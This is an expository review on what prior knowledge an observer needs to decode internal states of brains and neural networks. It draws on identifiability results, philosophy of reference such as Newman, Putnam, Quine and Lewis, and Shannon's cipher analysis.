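# What an observer needs to know to interpret a system's internal states

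## The observer's problem and the kinds of prior knowledge

Brains and artificial neural networks have patterns of activity that change with what the system encounters. Scientists commonly treat these patterns as representations, meaning states that stand for something, such as a face, a place, or the subject of a sentence. Someone who records the patterns from outside gets only numbers. Neuroscientists call it decoding when they use these numbers to work out what a person or animal saw or meant to do, and researchers on artificial networks call similar work interpretability. They nearly always know a great deal before they start, such as which pictures were on the screen or what text went into the network. It is less clear how much of this knowledge they need. In the limiting case, an observer has none of it and must work out what the patterns represent from the statistical relations among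 them.

An ordinary computer file illustrates the problem. A file of one million bytes with no header, the opening stretch that normally identifies the format, can be read as a picture or as sound. A program that draws the bytes as grey pixels in rows of 1,000 will produce a square picture, and one that plays them at 8,000 one-byte samples a second will produce 125 seconds of sound. Each program is a decoder, a procedure that takes recorded states and returns a reading of their content, and both use every byte. Lässig (2025), in *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks*, treats bit strings as the standard case of an ambiguous representation: one decoder turns the string into a JPEG image, another turns it into an MP3 recording, and nothing inherent in the string fixes its content.

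In practice that is a little too strong. If the million bytes came from a photograph, each row of pixels will resemble the row above, so the numbers will nearly repeat every 1,000 bytes, and an observer could find the width without instructions. The Voyager spacecraft carry a real example, phonograph records on which a committee under the astronomer Carl Sagan put 115 images in analog form, on the same disc as greetings and music (NASA, *Images on the Golden Record*). The engraved cover explains how to decode the images. According to NASA's *The Golden Record Cover*, it gives the waveform that opens a picture, the duration of one picture line (about 8 milliseconds), the number of vertical lines (512) and a copy of the first picture, a circle, for checking the ratio of height to width.

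The programmer behind *Voyager Golden Record*, a personal web page, knew from the start that the audio contained pictures. Plotting a digital copy at various widths showed a band that recurred about every 380 samples, and starting a new line at each strong pulse produced a recognisable circle. But a later picture, a map of the Sun's location, came out upside down compared with the official version. The programmer could not have detected this problem from the circle, which looks the same either way up.

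### States, labels and relations

An internal state is a pattern of activity inside a system, such as the firing of a set of neurons. *Use and usability*, a review by Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), uses the phrase neutrally, for measured states that may or may not qualify as representations. In an artificial network, the state is usually an activation, the list of numbers (a vector) that one layer produces for a given input. The content of a state is what it represents. A label is a statement of what was present or meant when a particular recorded state occurred, such as "a dog was on the screen".

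Without labels, only relational structure remains, which consists of the similarities, distances or correlations among the states or among the units that carry them. The amount of this structure grows faster than the number of states. A set of n states has n(n−1)/2 pairwise distances, so 3 states have 3 distances and 93 states have 4,278.

Whether a state represents anything depends on how "represent" is defined. In the loosest usage that Baker and colleagues describe, a state represents whatever it carries information about, meaning whatever it statistically depends on. Heart rate represents excitement in this sense. A stricter usage requires the information to be relevant to the system's goals, to be in a format that the rest of the system could plausibly read, or both. The retina's output carries information about which object is in view, but extracting it takes a complicated computation,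 whereas later visual areas hold it in a form that a simple weighted sum can extract. Whether information is usable also depends on the reader, since an encrypted file represents its original contents only for someone who has the key.

The strictest usage reserves the word "representation" for states that the system uses. Use is causal, so the best evidence for it comes from changing the state directly. In *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, Pohl, Walker and colleagues describe an experiment in which stimulating neurons with a preferred direction of motion shifted the subject's reports of motion toward that direction.

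Knowing that a state depends on something does not settle what the state represents. A cell in the primary visual cortex that fires for a bright patch beside a dark one carries information about an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects and a small element of texture. In the loosest sense, it represents all three. Labels do not always help. In a toy example from Pohl and colleagues, an experimenter looks for the brain's response to ripeness using a kind of apple that tends to be red when ripe and green when not. A response to colour will look like a response to ripeness, however many apples the experimenter labels. To tell the two apart, the experimenter needs apples that are both ripe and green.

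### A matching with three states

Suppose an observer records three states, A, B and C, and finds the distances AB = 1, BC = 2 and AC = 2.5. The observer also has a map of three known concepts, on which cat and dog are 1 apart, dog and car are 2 apart, and cat and car are 2.5 apart. Of the six ways to pair the states with the concepts, only pairing A with cat, B with dog and C with car reproduces all three distances. Each of the other five gets at least two distances wrong, so the observer can single out one matching from the distances alone.

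If we now shorten AC to 2 and make the same change on the concept map, C is equally far from A and B. C must still be the car, but A can be the cat and B the dog, or the other way round, and both labellings fit perfectly. Swapping A and B is a symmetry, a relabelling that leaves the relational structure unchanged, so an observer cannot use the structure to tell the two labellings apart, even with more precise measurements. If all three distances are equal, all six pairings fit. With only two states, the ambiguity is unavoidable because the single distance between them is the same from both ends. As expected, Lässig found chance performance with two units in an experiment on digit-reading networks.

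Near-symmetries also cause problems. If AC were 2.05 and BC 2.00, the matching would be unique in theory, but a measurement error of 0.1 would hide the difference. Similarly, *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) reports that in independently trained networks, approximate and data-dependent symmetries significantly affect whether a given feature ends up on the same neuron in each network, even after the exact symmetries among neurons are removed.

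The unique matching depended on prior knowledge too, because the observer had a map with the concepts already named. Without that map, distances of 1, 2 and 2.5 could equally describe three villages or three shades of green. The observer also assumed that distance between states tracks dissimilarity between concepts, on the same scale, and that the three states stood for these three concepts and no others. The last assumption matters because a map of 1,000 concepts contains about 166 million triples, many of which will form nearly the same triangle.

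With larger sets of states, which supply more constraints, the method can work on real data. Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Is my "red" your "red"?*, aligned the similarity judgments of groups of people with typical colour vision, over 93 colours, without using the colours' names. An earlier paper by the same group, *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* (2023), compared human ratings with those of language models. The algorithm searched for the correspondence that best preserved the distances between colours, and the researchers used the labels only afterwards, to score the result. It correctly matched 91.4% of the colours between people and GPT-4, compared with 1.08% by chance.

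Between people's colour judgements and LAB, a standard mathematical colour space, the method matched 4.3% of the colours, although the two sets of distances correlated at 0.71 when the researchers paired the colours by name. Two structures can evidently be similar overall without the similarity showing which item in one corresponds to which item in the other. In every comparison, the researchers also knew that both sets of distances covered the same 93 colours.

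### Ambiguity and identifiability

Lässig proposes a measure of how much a representation leaves open. Ambiguity is the conditional entropy H(I|R), the average uncertainty about the interpretation I that remains once the representation R is given:

H(I|R) = −Σ p(r) Σ p(i|r) log₂ p(i|r)

The inner sum runs over interpretations i and the outer one over representations r. When k interpretations are equally likely, the uncertainty is log₂ k bits. In the three-state example the observer starts with six possible pairings, or about 2.58 bits. Three different distances bring this down to 0. The version with AC equal to BC leaves 1 bit, and the version with all distances equal leaves the whole 2.58. (Each figure is for one particular structure; H(I|R) averages over all the structures that might turn up.)

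Strictly, though, these figures measure H(I|R,C) rather than H(I|R), where C is the context, or whatever else the observer knows. Here, C is the concept map and the assumption that it covers the right concepts. Without C, the possible interpretations include everything that three states could stand for, and nobody has a defensible way to assign probabilities to them. Additional knowledge cannot raise the average uncertainty, so H(I|R) can be very large even when H(I|R,C) is small.

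Lässig acknowledges measuring only the version with context, which in those experiments included the kind of network, the dataset, the architecture and the kind of thing to decode. Lässig treats this as a practical limit, arguing that a decoder trained on sufficiently varied networks might infer the context from structure. Even then, the decoder would depend on context, because it would use what it had learned from those other networks.

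Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the available data and the stated assumptions determine it uniquely. Wu (2026) stresses in *Beyond ICA* that identifiability concerns the ideal case in which the observer knows the distribution of the data exactly, so any remaining ambiguity does not come from a shortage of data. Some ambiguity usually does remain, and statisticians then say the quantity is identifiable "up to" a named symmetry. In the version of the example with AC equal to BC, the matching is identifiable up to a swap of A and B.

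The leftover symmetry for the vectors inside a network may be any invertible linear transformation, only rotations and reflections, or only changes in the order and signs of the variables. In *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) argue that order and sign generally cannot be recovered, since there is no reasonable way to decide whether an object's horizontal position should run from left to right or right to left.

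Nelson and colleagues also separate two properties that earlier work had treated as one. Statistical identifiability means that training the same kind of model again yields the same representation, up to a simple transformation. Structural identifiability means that the representation matches the hidden variables that generated the data. A model could have the first without the second. Even with both, an observer might find a variable that corresponds exactly to temperature and not know that it represents temperature.

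### What an observer can bring

Prior knowledge is anything the observer uses beyond the recorded states, including assumptions built into a method. The tied version of the example, in which A and B are interchangeable, helps show what each kind of prior knowledge can do.

Some prior knowledge concerns the form of the code. The observer may assume that the code is sparse (only a few variables are active at a time), linear, or smooth. In *Complete or Sparse*, Zhou and Klindt (2026) prove that for networks trained with labels, the best encoders are linear in the hidden variables if the representation has at least as many dimensions as there are hidden variables. If it has fewer, recovery generically fails. Even with enough dimensions, the result is a mixture of the variables, and separating them requires further constraints. Assumptions about form can isolate a variable, but they don't show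 what it represents or distinguish A from B.

An observer can use statistics about the world a system represents to work out what its internal states stand for. If the observer knows that the system encounters ten cats for every dog, and state A occurs ten times as often as state B, then A probably stands for cats. The Voyager programmer relied on a weaker statistical fact, that neighbouring lines of a picture resemble each other.

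A reference system is a comparable system whose contents the observer already knows. The concept map was, in effect, a reference system. Such a system helps only to the extent that it is organised like the one being interpreted, which the observer has to assume or check.

Paired examples are items seen in two systems or media at once, such as an image with its caption. In the tied example, one pair is enough. If A occurs while a photograph known to show a cat is in view, B must be the dog. Larger symmetries require more pairs. For example, fixing an unknown linear map between two 100-dimensional spaces takes 100 independent pairs.

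With full labels, the observer is told what was present for every state used to build the decoder, so no matching is needed for those states. The observer still has to determine whether the decoder works on new states, and whether the label names what the state represents or, as with the apples, something that goes along with it.

The system's history includes the data a network learned from, or the evolution and experience that shaped a brain. A system that has never encountered a car is unlikely to have a state that represents one. History may also partly determine what a state represents. Baker and colleagues note that some researchers count a state as a representation only if there is evidence that a process of selection supported its causal role. On that view, two systems with identical states could differ in what those states represent.

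Finally, the observer may be able to intervene by changing an internal state and watching what the system does. This is a form of access as much as knowledge. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, compare it to having a magnet. Two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, are indistinguishable to anyone who can only look at them, weigh them or pick them up, but a magnet makes the difference observable. In the tied example, the observer could produce state A and see whether the animal behaves as it does toward cats or toward dogs. That would break the tie, provided the observer can recognise the behaviour. If the only visible effect is another pattern of unlabelled activity, the intervention adds to the relational structure, but the observer still has no labels for it.

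## Philosophical arguments about whether structure fixes meaning

In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Bertrand Russell considered a version of the observer's problem in which the known states are a person's own perceptions. He argued that we have to infer the rest of the world from these. If we hear two different pitches, two different stimuli must have reached the ear, so the stimuli behind all audible pitches must form a series, ordered by some property that corresponds to pitch. But we cannot tell what that property is like in itself. On this view, we know only the structure of the external world.

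The mathematician Max Newman published an objection a year later, and philosophers have argued ever since about how far structure can fix meaning. The debate mixes the question of what makes a state or word mean what it does with the question of how an outsider could find out. The answers can differ, since an event in the distant past might determine what a state represents but leave no trace an observer could use.

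### Newman's objection

In *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, Newman (1928) begins by defining sameness of structure. Two systems have the same structure if we can pair their members one to one so that the first system's relation holds between its members exactly when the second system's relation holds between their partners. For example, a diagram with a dot for each person in a group and a line between each pair of acquaintances has the same structure as the group, even though dots are unlike people and lines are unlike acquaintance.

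If Russell is right, and we know nothing about the relation that organises the world except that it exists, then we know only that there is some relation R under which the world has structure W. But in the logic Russell used, any set of pairs counts as a relation, so given enough objects, we can always choose pairs that produce W. The claim that such a relation exists is therefore true of every collection of the right size, and we learn from it only how many objects there are.

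In one of Newman's examples, A knows B, B knows C, C knows D and D knows A, while the other two pairs are strangers, so acquaintance among the four people forms a ring. Four people make six pairs, which allows 64 possible patterns of acquaintance, and only 3 of them are rings. Learning that acquaintance forms a ring therefore rules out the other 61 patterns, but learning only that some relation forms a ring rules out none, because we can define such a relation on any four things. For example, the pairs teapot–Moon, Moon–Napoleon, Napoleon–7 and 7–teapot make up a relation that forms a ring.

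Newman anticipated the objection that such a list is not a real relation. He took another set of four objects, named a, α, β and γ, and a relation that links a to each of the others and makes no other links. If we defined this relation by listing its pairs, Newman would call it "fictitious". But "denoted by letters of different alphabets" links exactly the same pairs, and it is a genuine, if trivial, relation. Similar relations can be found for any number of objects and any structure. Russell would have to say that the world's relation is an important one, and Newman could see no way to compare the importance of relations when all we know about them is which objects they link.

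Newman did not conclude that structure is uninformative. A statement about structure has content when it concerns a definite relation that we already understand, and Newman suggested that Russell should admit direct knowledge of one such relation, nearness in space, time and causation. Russell largely agreed in a letter of 24 April 1928, explaining that he had always assumed that perceptions and the physical world were continuous in space and time. (Landini (2018), in *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy*, argues that the printed letter is missing a crucial "not".)

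An observer with recordings is in a better position than Russell, because the distances between recorded states are a definite, measured relation. A report of those distances could be false, so Newman's objection does not apply to it. The objection does apply if the observer says only that the states represent something in the world with the same structure. That claim is true whatever the recordings contain, as long as the world has enough parts. To make a substantive claim, the observer has to name the relation in the world that the distances are supposed to match. In the colour experiments by Kawakita and colleagues, that relation was judged similarity, and the matching mostly failed when the researchers used distances in a standard colour space instead.

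### Observers who know more than structure

In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), Hilary Putnam argued that even if we knew whether each sentence of a language would be true in every possible situation, we still could not tell what its words refer to.

The argument works by shuffling the objects. In a small world that contains a cat called Tibbles, a mat, a cherry and a tree, we can swap the cat with the cherry and the mat with the tree, and write π(x) for whatever x is swapped with. Each name now refers to π of its old referent, so "Tibbles" refers to the cherry and "the mat" refers to the tree. Each predicate changes to compensate, so "on" now applies to π(x) and π(y) exactly when x is on y in the ordinary sense. "Tibbles is on the mat" is now about the cherry and the tree, but it is still true exactly when the cat is on the mat. Every other sentence also keeps its truth conditions, and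 the same method works for any shuffle of any set of objects.

Putnam's shuffle is more general than the symmetries in the three-state example, where swapping A and B preserved the distances only if C was equally far from both. The shuffle works on any structure because it reinterprets the relations along with the objects. If the observer in that example could redefine "distance" for each pairing, all six pairings would fit even with three different distances. The matching was unique only because the observer had already fixed what "distance" meant on both sides.

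In *Word and Object* (1960), W. V. Quine imagines a linguist who meets a community whose language nobody has translated. The linguist can see what the speakers see, hear what they say, and test when they agree or disagree with a sentence. A rabbit runs past and someone says "Gavagai". After enough trials, the linguist can establish that people accept the sentence when a rabbit is in view and reject it otherwise. In this report's terms, the linguist is an observer with as many labelled examples as they could want.

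Quine thought the word would still be open to several readings. "Gavagai" could refer to rabbits, to undetached parts of rabbits, or to brief stages in the lives of rabbits, which are all present on the same occasions. Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at part of one. No rabbit could separate these readings the way a ripe green apple could separate ripeness from redness in the earlier example. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but would first have to translate "is the same as", and different translations of that phrase would support different readings of "gavagai". Quine concluded that there is no fact about which reading is correct.

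These two arguments differ in practical importance for someone decoding a brain. A researcher who establishes that a pattern means either "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part" has learned nearly everything most people would want to know. Confusing cats with cherries would be a serious error, but that reading fits only with a very contrived reinterpretation of "on". Most replies to Putnam try to explain why we are justified in rejecting such reinterpretations.

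### What the replies add

David Lewis answered that some properties are more natural than others. *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983) and *Putnam's Paradox* (1984) argue that the world itself is divided into kinds, and that words refer to the most natural candidates that fit their use. Cats, for example, resemble one another in a way that the members of a shuffled category do not. Putnam had expected such a reply and objected that any theory of reference only adds more sentences, whose words can be reinterpreted in the same way. Lewis responded that reference is constrained by whether the candidates are natural, not by whether a sentence calling them natural comes out true.

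The prior knowledge here is a ranking of possible contents that the observer brings to the recordings. Researchers routinely rely on such a ranking. For example, they ask whether a neuron responds to faces and never consider "faces before noon and teapots afterwards". Where the ranking comes from is a separate question. Kleiner's *The Newman Problem of Consciousness Science* reviews objections to Lewis's solution: the kinds that count as natural may change as science progresses, and identifying them may require a description of the world that already goes beyond structure. A ranking that suits human researchers could also be wrong for a system that sorts things differently.

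In Donald Davidson's *Radical Interpretation* (1973), the interpreter knows which sentences a speaker holds true and in what circumstances. A speaker holds a sentence true partly because of what it means and partly because of what the speaker believes, so the interpreter must infer both meaning and belief from the same evidence. To make this possible, Davidson applies a principle of charity, assuming that the speaker is mostly right by the interpreter's standards. If Kurt generally accepts "Es regnet" when it is raining nearby, the interpreter concludes that the sentence means that it is raining. The interpreter's own beliefs about the world thus serve as the reference for assigning meanings. Davidson accepted that more than one interpretation might survive, and compared choosing between them to choosing between Fahrenheit and Celsius.

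In 1974, Lewis proposed a version that gives the interpreter more information. As Chalmers (2025) explains in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Davidson's interpreter has only behaviour to work from, whereas Lewis's knows every physical fact about a man named Karl, including what goes on inside his head. The interpreter must use these facts to "solve for the rest", meaning Karl's beliefs, desires and meanings. Lewis allows the interpreter general knowledge of persons, but no other knowledge of Karl in particular at the start. The interpreter should credit Karl with the beliefs and desires that someone with his life history ought to have, and these should make sense of what he does. Lewis hoped that such principles would leave no serious ambiguity, but did not prove it.

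Lewis admitted that interpreting Karl was not a real-life task, since nobody has all the physical facts about a person. Chalmers points out that we can come close to having them for an AI system, whose structure, weights and activations are open to inspection. But we have much less general knowledge to guide the interpretation of an AI system than Lewis had for persons. Chalmers thinks one principle probably carries over, because it is part of what having beliefs and desires means: a system tends to do what it believes will bring about what it desires. This principle still allows more than one interpretation of the same behavior. A robot that turns left may want to reach a charger that it believes is on the left, or to avoid one that it believes is on the right.

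### Causes and histories

Other philosophers look for content in a state's connections to the world. Fred Dretske gave an exact definition of one such connection in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981). A signal r carries the information that s is F when

P(s is F | r, k) = 1, while P(s is F | k) < 1,

where k is what the receiver already knows about the possibilities. Dretske illustrates k with a peanut hidden under one of four shells. Someone who has already found two of the shells empty, and now sees that a third is empty, learns that the peanut is under the fourth. A newcomer who sees the same empty shell learns only that the peanut is somewhere else. So, even in a theory that treats information as an objective matter of probabilities, what a signal tells someone depends on their prior knowledge.

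By this definition, a signal cannot carry false information, yet beliefs and perceptions are sometimes wrong. Dretske and Ruth Millikan both explained such errors by what a state is *supposed* to do, which depends on learning or natural selection. A standard example is a kind of bacterium that contains tiny magnets. In the northern hemisphere, these pull it toward magnetic north and therefore downward, away from surface water with enough oxygen to kill it. The magnets respond to the magnetic field, but Millikan argues in *Biosemantics* (1989) that they represent the direction of oxygen-poor water, because the parts of the bacterium that use the signal benefit only if oxygen-poor water lies that way. A bacterium moved to the southern hemisphere would misrepresent that direction and probably die.

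An observer could record the position of the magnets for years without discovering any of this. To apply Dretske's definition, the observer needs to know what was happening in the world when each state occurred, which amounts to having labels. Millikan's account also requires knowing what the state was selected for. Both accounts avoid Newman's problem because they specify the relation that connects a state to its content, but that relation involves facts that aren't in the recordings.

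Chalmers groups theories of mental content by whether they rely on the information a state carries or on how the system uses the state. Theories based on information work fairly well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as addition or democracy. Theories based on use handle abstract concepts better but often can't determine which of several candidate meanings is correct. Many recent theories therefore combine information and use.

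If any theory of this kind is right, internal structure cannot settle all content even in principle. Putnam had argued as much in 1975, in a thought experiment about a planet where the clear liquid in the rivers is not H₂O but a different substance, XYZ. A person on Earth and an exact duplicate there would have the same internal structure, yet one would have thoughts about H₂O and the other about XYZ. (We have to overlook the water in the duplicate's own body.)

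### The case that structure does fix content

Many neuroscientists describe the brain as containing maps and models, and a map seems to have its content because of its structure. Facchin's *Neural Representations Unobserved* sets out a widely used account by the philosopher Paweł Gładziejewski, which has four conditions. The internal pattern must be structurally similar to its target, the similarity must guide what the system does, it must be able to guide the system even when the target is absent, and the system must be able to detect errors. Structural similarity means that each part of the pattern corresponds to one part of the target, and whenever a relation R holds between two parts of the pattern, a relation R* holds between the corresponding parts of the target. On a map, for instance, if the dot for town a is to the left of the dot for town b, then town a is west of town b.

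The similarity condition alone is open to Newman's objection, since it requires only that some R and some R* exist. Facchin accepts that a sufficiently unnatural mapping will always produce a similarity but, following the philosopher Nicholas Shea, sets such mappings aside because a brain could not exploit them. The account therefore depends mostly on the condition about guiding action. A better map gives a traveller a better chance of arriving. If we can show that a rat's success depends in the same way on how well a pattern in its brain matches the layout of a maze, we have a reason to prefer that match to countless others. To show this, we need to know the maze and watch the rat.

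Facchin also distinguishes how a target is represented from which target is represented. The arrangement of dots on a map determines how it depicts a region, but how people made and use the map determines which region it depicts. A map of an imaginary island would not be a map of a real island even if it happened to fit one perfectly. Facchin concludes that nobody has observed structural representations in the brain, whether in the responses of single neurons, in maps across the cortex or in the activity of whole populations of neurons.

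Mamak and Miłkowski (2025), in *Meaning from matching*, defend structural content against this criticism. In their account, the brain uses many correspondences at once and checks them against each other, much as a text-recognition program can use the surrounding letters to work out a smudged one. The brain can then detect an error when the correspondences are inconsistent. This helps explain how content could make a difference inside a brain. It helps an observer less, because Putnam's shuffle also leaves every internal check intact. Sentences that are consistent when read as being about cats remain consistent when read as being about cherries. Mamak and Miłkowski's definition of partial correspondence is also very easy to satisfy, since the match has to hold for only some items and some categories. Their further requirement that the system use the correspondence to prepare for action does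 narrow the possibilities.

Richmond, in *What is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, offers a different explanation of why talk of representation is so useful to neuroscientists. In Richmond's view, it lets them project a structure they already understand onto one they don't. For example, someone who found an unfamiliar computer on a beach would try describing its circuits as logic gates and its signals as 0s and 1s. Historians did something similar with the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek device of bronze gears, when they described a pin that moves in a slot in terms of the Moon's uneven motion across the sky.

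The Antikythera mechanism is probably the most encouraging case here for reading content from structure. Freeth and colleagues reported in *Decoding the ancient Greek astronomical calculator known as the Antikythera Mechanism* (2006) that one gear had 223 teeth, which is also the number of lunar months after which eclipses repeat. The match is hard to dismiss as coincidence. But only someone who knows the eclipse cycle would recognize it, and the researchers could also read Greek inscriptions on the device.

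### The structure of experience

Some philosophers make the stronger claim that relations are all there is to conscious experience. Lyre (2022), in *Neurophenomenal structuralism*, holds that each experience is what it is because of its place in a network of similarities and differences, and that structures in the brain mirror this network. The experience of a shade of red is whatever stands in that shade's relations to all the other colours. It would then make no sense to suppose that one person's red is another's green if their colour experiences have exactly the same relations.

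Lyre recognises that the brain seems to face Newman's problem too. Light, sound and chemicals all become electrical activity at the senses, so the brain receives only differences in the strength and timing of signals. If it had only an unspecified ordering, ">", the symbol could mean "older than", "more jealous than" or any other ordering. Lyre's solution, which resembles Russell's reply to Newman, is that some relations in space and time carry over from the world into the brain, because the sense organs respond to changes in space and time. For example, if one flash comes before another, the response to it usually comes first.

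An outside observer can also use timing, since a recording preserves the order and spacing of events. This shared structure is real and does not depend on an arbitrary choice of relation. But it leaves much undecided, because a burst of activity once a second could be the response to a flashing light, a dripping tap or a finger tapping on the skin.

Newman's problem also affects scientific theories of experience. Kleiner's example is integrated information theory, which gives a procedure for calculating a mathematical structure from a description of any physical system in a given state, and identifies that structure with what the system experiences. If that claim means only that the system's experiences can be arranged in such a structure, it is true whenever there are enough experiences. With people, we can avoid the problem by pointing to the experiences we mean, but we cannot do that with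 a system that shares no language with us.

Kleiner and Ludwig (2023), in *What is a Mathematical Structure of Conscious Experience?*, propose a stricter definition that requires something in the experience to correspond to the relation itself. Their test uses variations, which are changes from one experience to another. If the relation is similarity between two shades, for example, there must be an experience of similarity that persists through every change of shades that preserves the relation and disappears in every change that breaks it. A relation made up by listing pairs would fail this test, so the definition answers Newman's objection.

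Kleiner's definition has a limit that bears on the three-state example. It characterises structures by their symmetries, so it cannot distinguish two different structures that both lack symmetry. Kleiner's main response is that a single relation with no symmetry does not qualify as a structure of experience. But for an observer trying to match states to contents, a structure without symmetry is the best case, because it allows only one matching. The definition is meant to specify when a structure belongs to experience, not to find such a matching, and applying it requires access to the experience. *How-tests for consciousness and direct neurophenomenal structuralism* similarly concedes that its proposed mapping from brain to experience cannot begin without some form of first-person access.

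### The octopus

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller brought the debate to language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). In their thought experiment, two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is excellent at finding statistical patterns. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers one of the islanders in the other's place. It manages small talk, but when the islander reports a bear attack and asks how to make a weapon from sticks, it cannot give a useful answer. Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate, which usually concerns something outside language. They conclude that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning.

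The prediction about behaviour has held up poorly. Bender and Koller tried the bear message on GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and got no sensible advice, but current models handle such requests easily. These models have learned from far more text than two islanders could exchange, including plenty about bears, and many have also been trained on images. The argument about meaning does not depend on the prediction, though, and philosophers have answered it in several ways.

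In *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argue that much of a concept's meaning lies in its role, or how it relates to other concepts, and that meaning does not require a link to objects. They say we can find out whether a model has captured these roles only by examining how its internal states relate to one another. Even if they are right, an observer who knew all of these relations would still need a way to tell which role belonged to which familiar concept.

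Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024) that a word's history can determine what it refers to. People can refer to the mathematician Peano while knowing almost nothing about him, because their use of the name goes back through other speakers to the man himself. The text a model learns from has the same sort of history, so the model's words might refer in the same way. The octopus's words could too, but their history would not help the octopus, or anyone studying it, find out what "coconut" refers to.

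Anders Søgaard makes the boldest reply in *Grounding the Vector Space of an Octopus* (2023), which argues that text alone probably is enough to learn what words refer to. The statistics of how concepts occur together are similar across languages and across media, because they all reflect the same world, so it should be possible to line up a space of words with a space of perceptions without any paired examples. Whether this works is an empirical question. Søgaard's proposal does assume that the learner has a second space with known contents. An octopus that had seen only the sea floor could perhaps match "up", "fall" and "eat", but it would have no perception to line up with "bear". (Theorists have since proved formal limits on learning meaning from text, for simplified languages.)

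### The experimenter's point of view

Romain Brette raised a related problem about brain recordings in *Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?* (2019). Neuroscientists often say that a neuron "encodes" some property of a stimulus, such as the angle of a bar on a screen. Brette objects that the code exists from the viewpoint of the experimenter, who knows what was on the screen. Suppose a neuron fires 20 times in response to both a faint vertical bar and a bright tilted one. An experimenter who keeps the brightness fixed can work out the angle from the number of spikes. The rest of the brain receives the spikes without information about the brightness. It also has no independent access to the angle, so Brette argues that it must build its knowledge from relations between sensory signals and its own actions.

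The journal published Brette's article with commentaries. David Barack and Andrew Jaegle, in *Codes, functions, and causes*, replied that Brette had misdescribed the causal claims, and that breaking a system into parts and asking what each encodes is a legitimate way to model it. Stevan Harnad, in *Codes, communication and cognition*, agreed that there is no one inside the head to read a code but thought that few researchers needed convincing. The example of the bar is arguably less troubling for large groups of neurons, which can carry information about both brightness and angle.

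Even so, Brette identifies a gap in what decoding can establish. A successful decoder shows that the recorded activity and the experimenter's knowledge of the conditions are together enough to recover the stimulus, but the brain may not have access to that knowledge. Brette's alternative also suggests that an animal has an advantage over someone who only watches its neurons, because the animal can move and see how its signals change.

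### From concepts to beliefs and goals

Most of these arguments concern what a word or state refers to. Chalmers argues that to understand an AI system we also need to know its propositional attitudes, such as believing that it is hot or wanting to win a game. Knowing which concepts are active is not enough, because *kill* and *humans* are both active in a system that represents "kill humans" and in one that represents "don't kill humans". Even knowing the complete proposition does not tell us whether the system believes it, wants it or is merely supposing it.

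Chalmers proposes "thought logging" as a long-term goal. A second system would take the computational facts about an AI system, and any relevant facts about its environment, and produce a running list of the AI system's attitudes. The log for a chess program might record the goal of winning, then a judgement with 80% confidence that a certain queen move would achieve it. A system that believes one thing may also count as believing endless trivial consequences of it, so the log would have to be limited to attitudes that are currently active or especially important.

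In principle, a complete theory of mental content and complete knowledge of the system should be enough to log the system's beliefs and other attitudes, but no such theory exists. Chalmers expects progress to take decades and thinks partial theories, for particular systems or attitudes, are more realistic. An observer using such a theory would still rely on substantial prior knowledge, because the theory would specify which physical or computational facts make a state a belief about one thing and not another.

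If Putnam was right about the two liquids, the log-writer still has to know what the system's surroundings contain. Chalmers suggests supplying those facts where they are available and otherwise settling for "narrow" content, which depends only on what is inside the system. The log-writer could then write "the clear liquid around here" instead of "water". That wouldn't require knowing the liquid's chemistry, but it would require finding out which internal states stand for "clear" and "liquid".

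## Mathematical results on what unlabelled data can determine

Philosophers disagree about whether structure can determine content in general. For simpler versions of the problem, mathematicians can prove how much an observer could work out without labels, and which assumptions make it possible. The oldest of these results comes from codebreaking.

### How much text it takes to break a cipher

In a substitution cipher, the sender consistently replaces each letter of the alphabet with another. An interceptor sees symbols without labels, yet people have solved such ciphers for centuries. In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), Claude Shannon worked out how much text solving one requires.

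Shannon's smallest example is a Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter by the same number of places and so has only 26 keys. Shannon opened a book at random, took the text that began "creases to", and calculated how likely each key was as more letters arrived. The correct reading had a probability of 3% after one letter, 4% after two, 11% after three and 37% after four. After five it was the only one left. The remaining uncertainty fell from 4.7 bits at the start to 4.1, 3.2, 2.0, 0.9 and finally 0. (Shannon's measure is a conditional entropy, like Lässig's measure of ambiguity.)

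The general formula needs two quantities: the uncertainty about the key, H(K), and the redundancy of the language, D. A substitution cipher has 26! possible keys, about 4 × 10²⁶, so H(K) is about 88 bits. D measures how predictable the language's letters are. A random letter carries log₂ 26, or 4.7 bits, but a letter of English carries only about 1.5 bits on a common modern estimate, because the letters before it help predict it. D is the difference, about 3.2 bits per letter.

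Of all the strings of N letters, then, only about one in 2^(DN) is plausible English. If we try every wrong key, the number that produce plausible English by accident will be about 2^(H(K) − DN). This falls to one when

N = H(K) / D = 88.4 / 3.2 ≈ 28 letters.

Shannon called this length the unicity distance. With much less text, several readings usually fit. With much more, there is nearly always only one.

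Shannon himself estimated 27 letters, using a slightly different calculation. In 1949 the accepted redundancy of English was lower, about 2.3 bits per letter, so determining the full key would take 38 letters. But a short message doesn't use the full key. According to *Information Theory* (2005), a set of course notes, a 30-letter message contains about 14 different letters on average. The key's entries for the other 12 could be rearranged in any of 479 million ways, all harmless symmetries that leave the reading unchanged. Shannon reported that in practice the threshold lay between 20 and 30 letters.

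A more flexible cipher requires more text. If the sender rotates through ten unrelated alphabets, the key has 884 bits and the unicity distance grows to about 276 letters. Uncertainty about the type of cipher matters much less. Shannon treated the type as part of the key, so not knowing which of three equally likely types the sender used adds only 1.6 bits. This calculation holds only if the sender used one of those three types.

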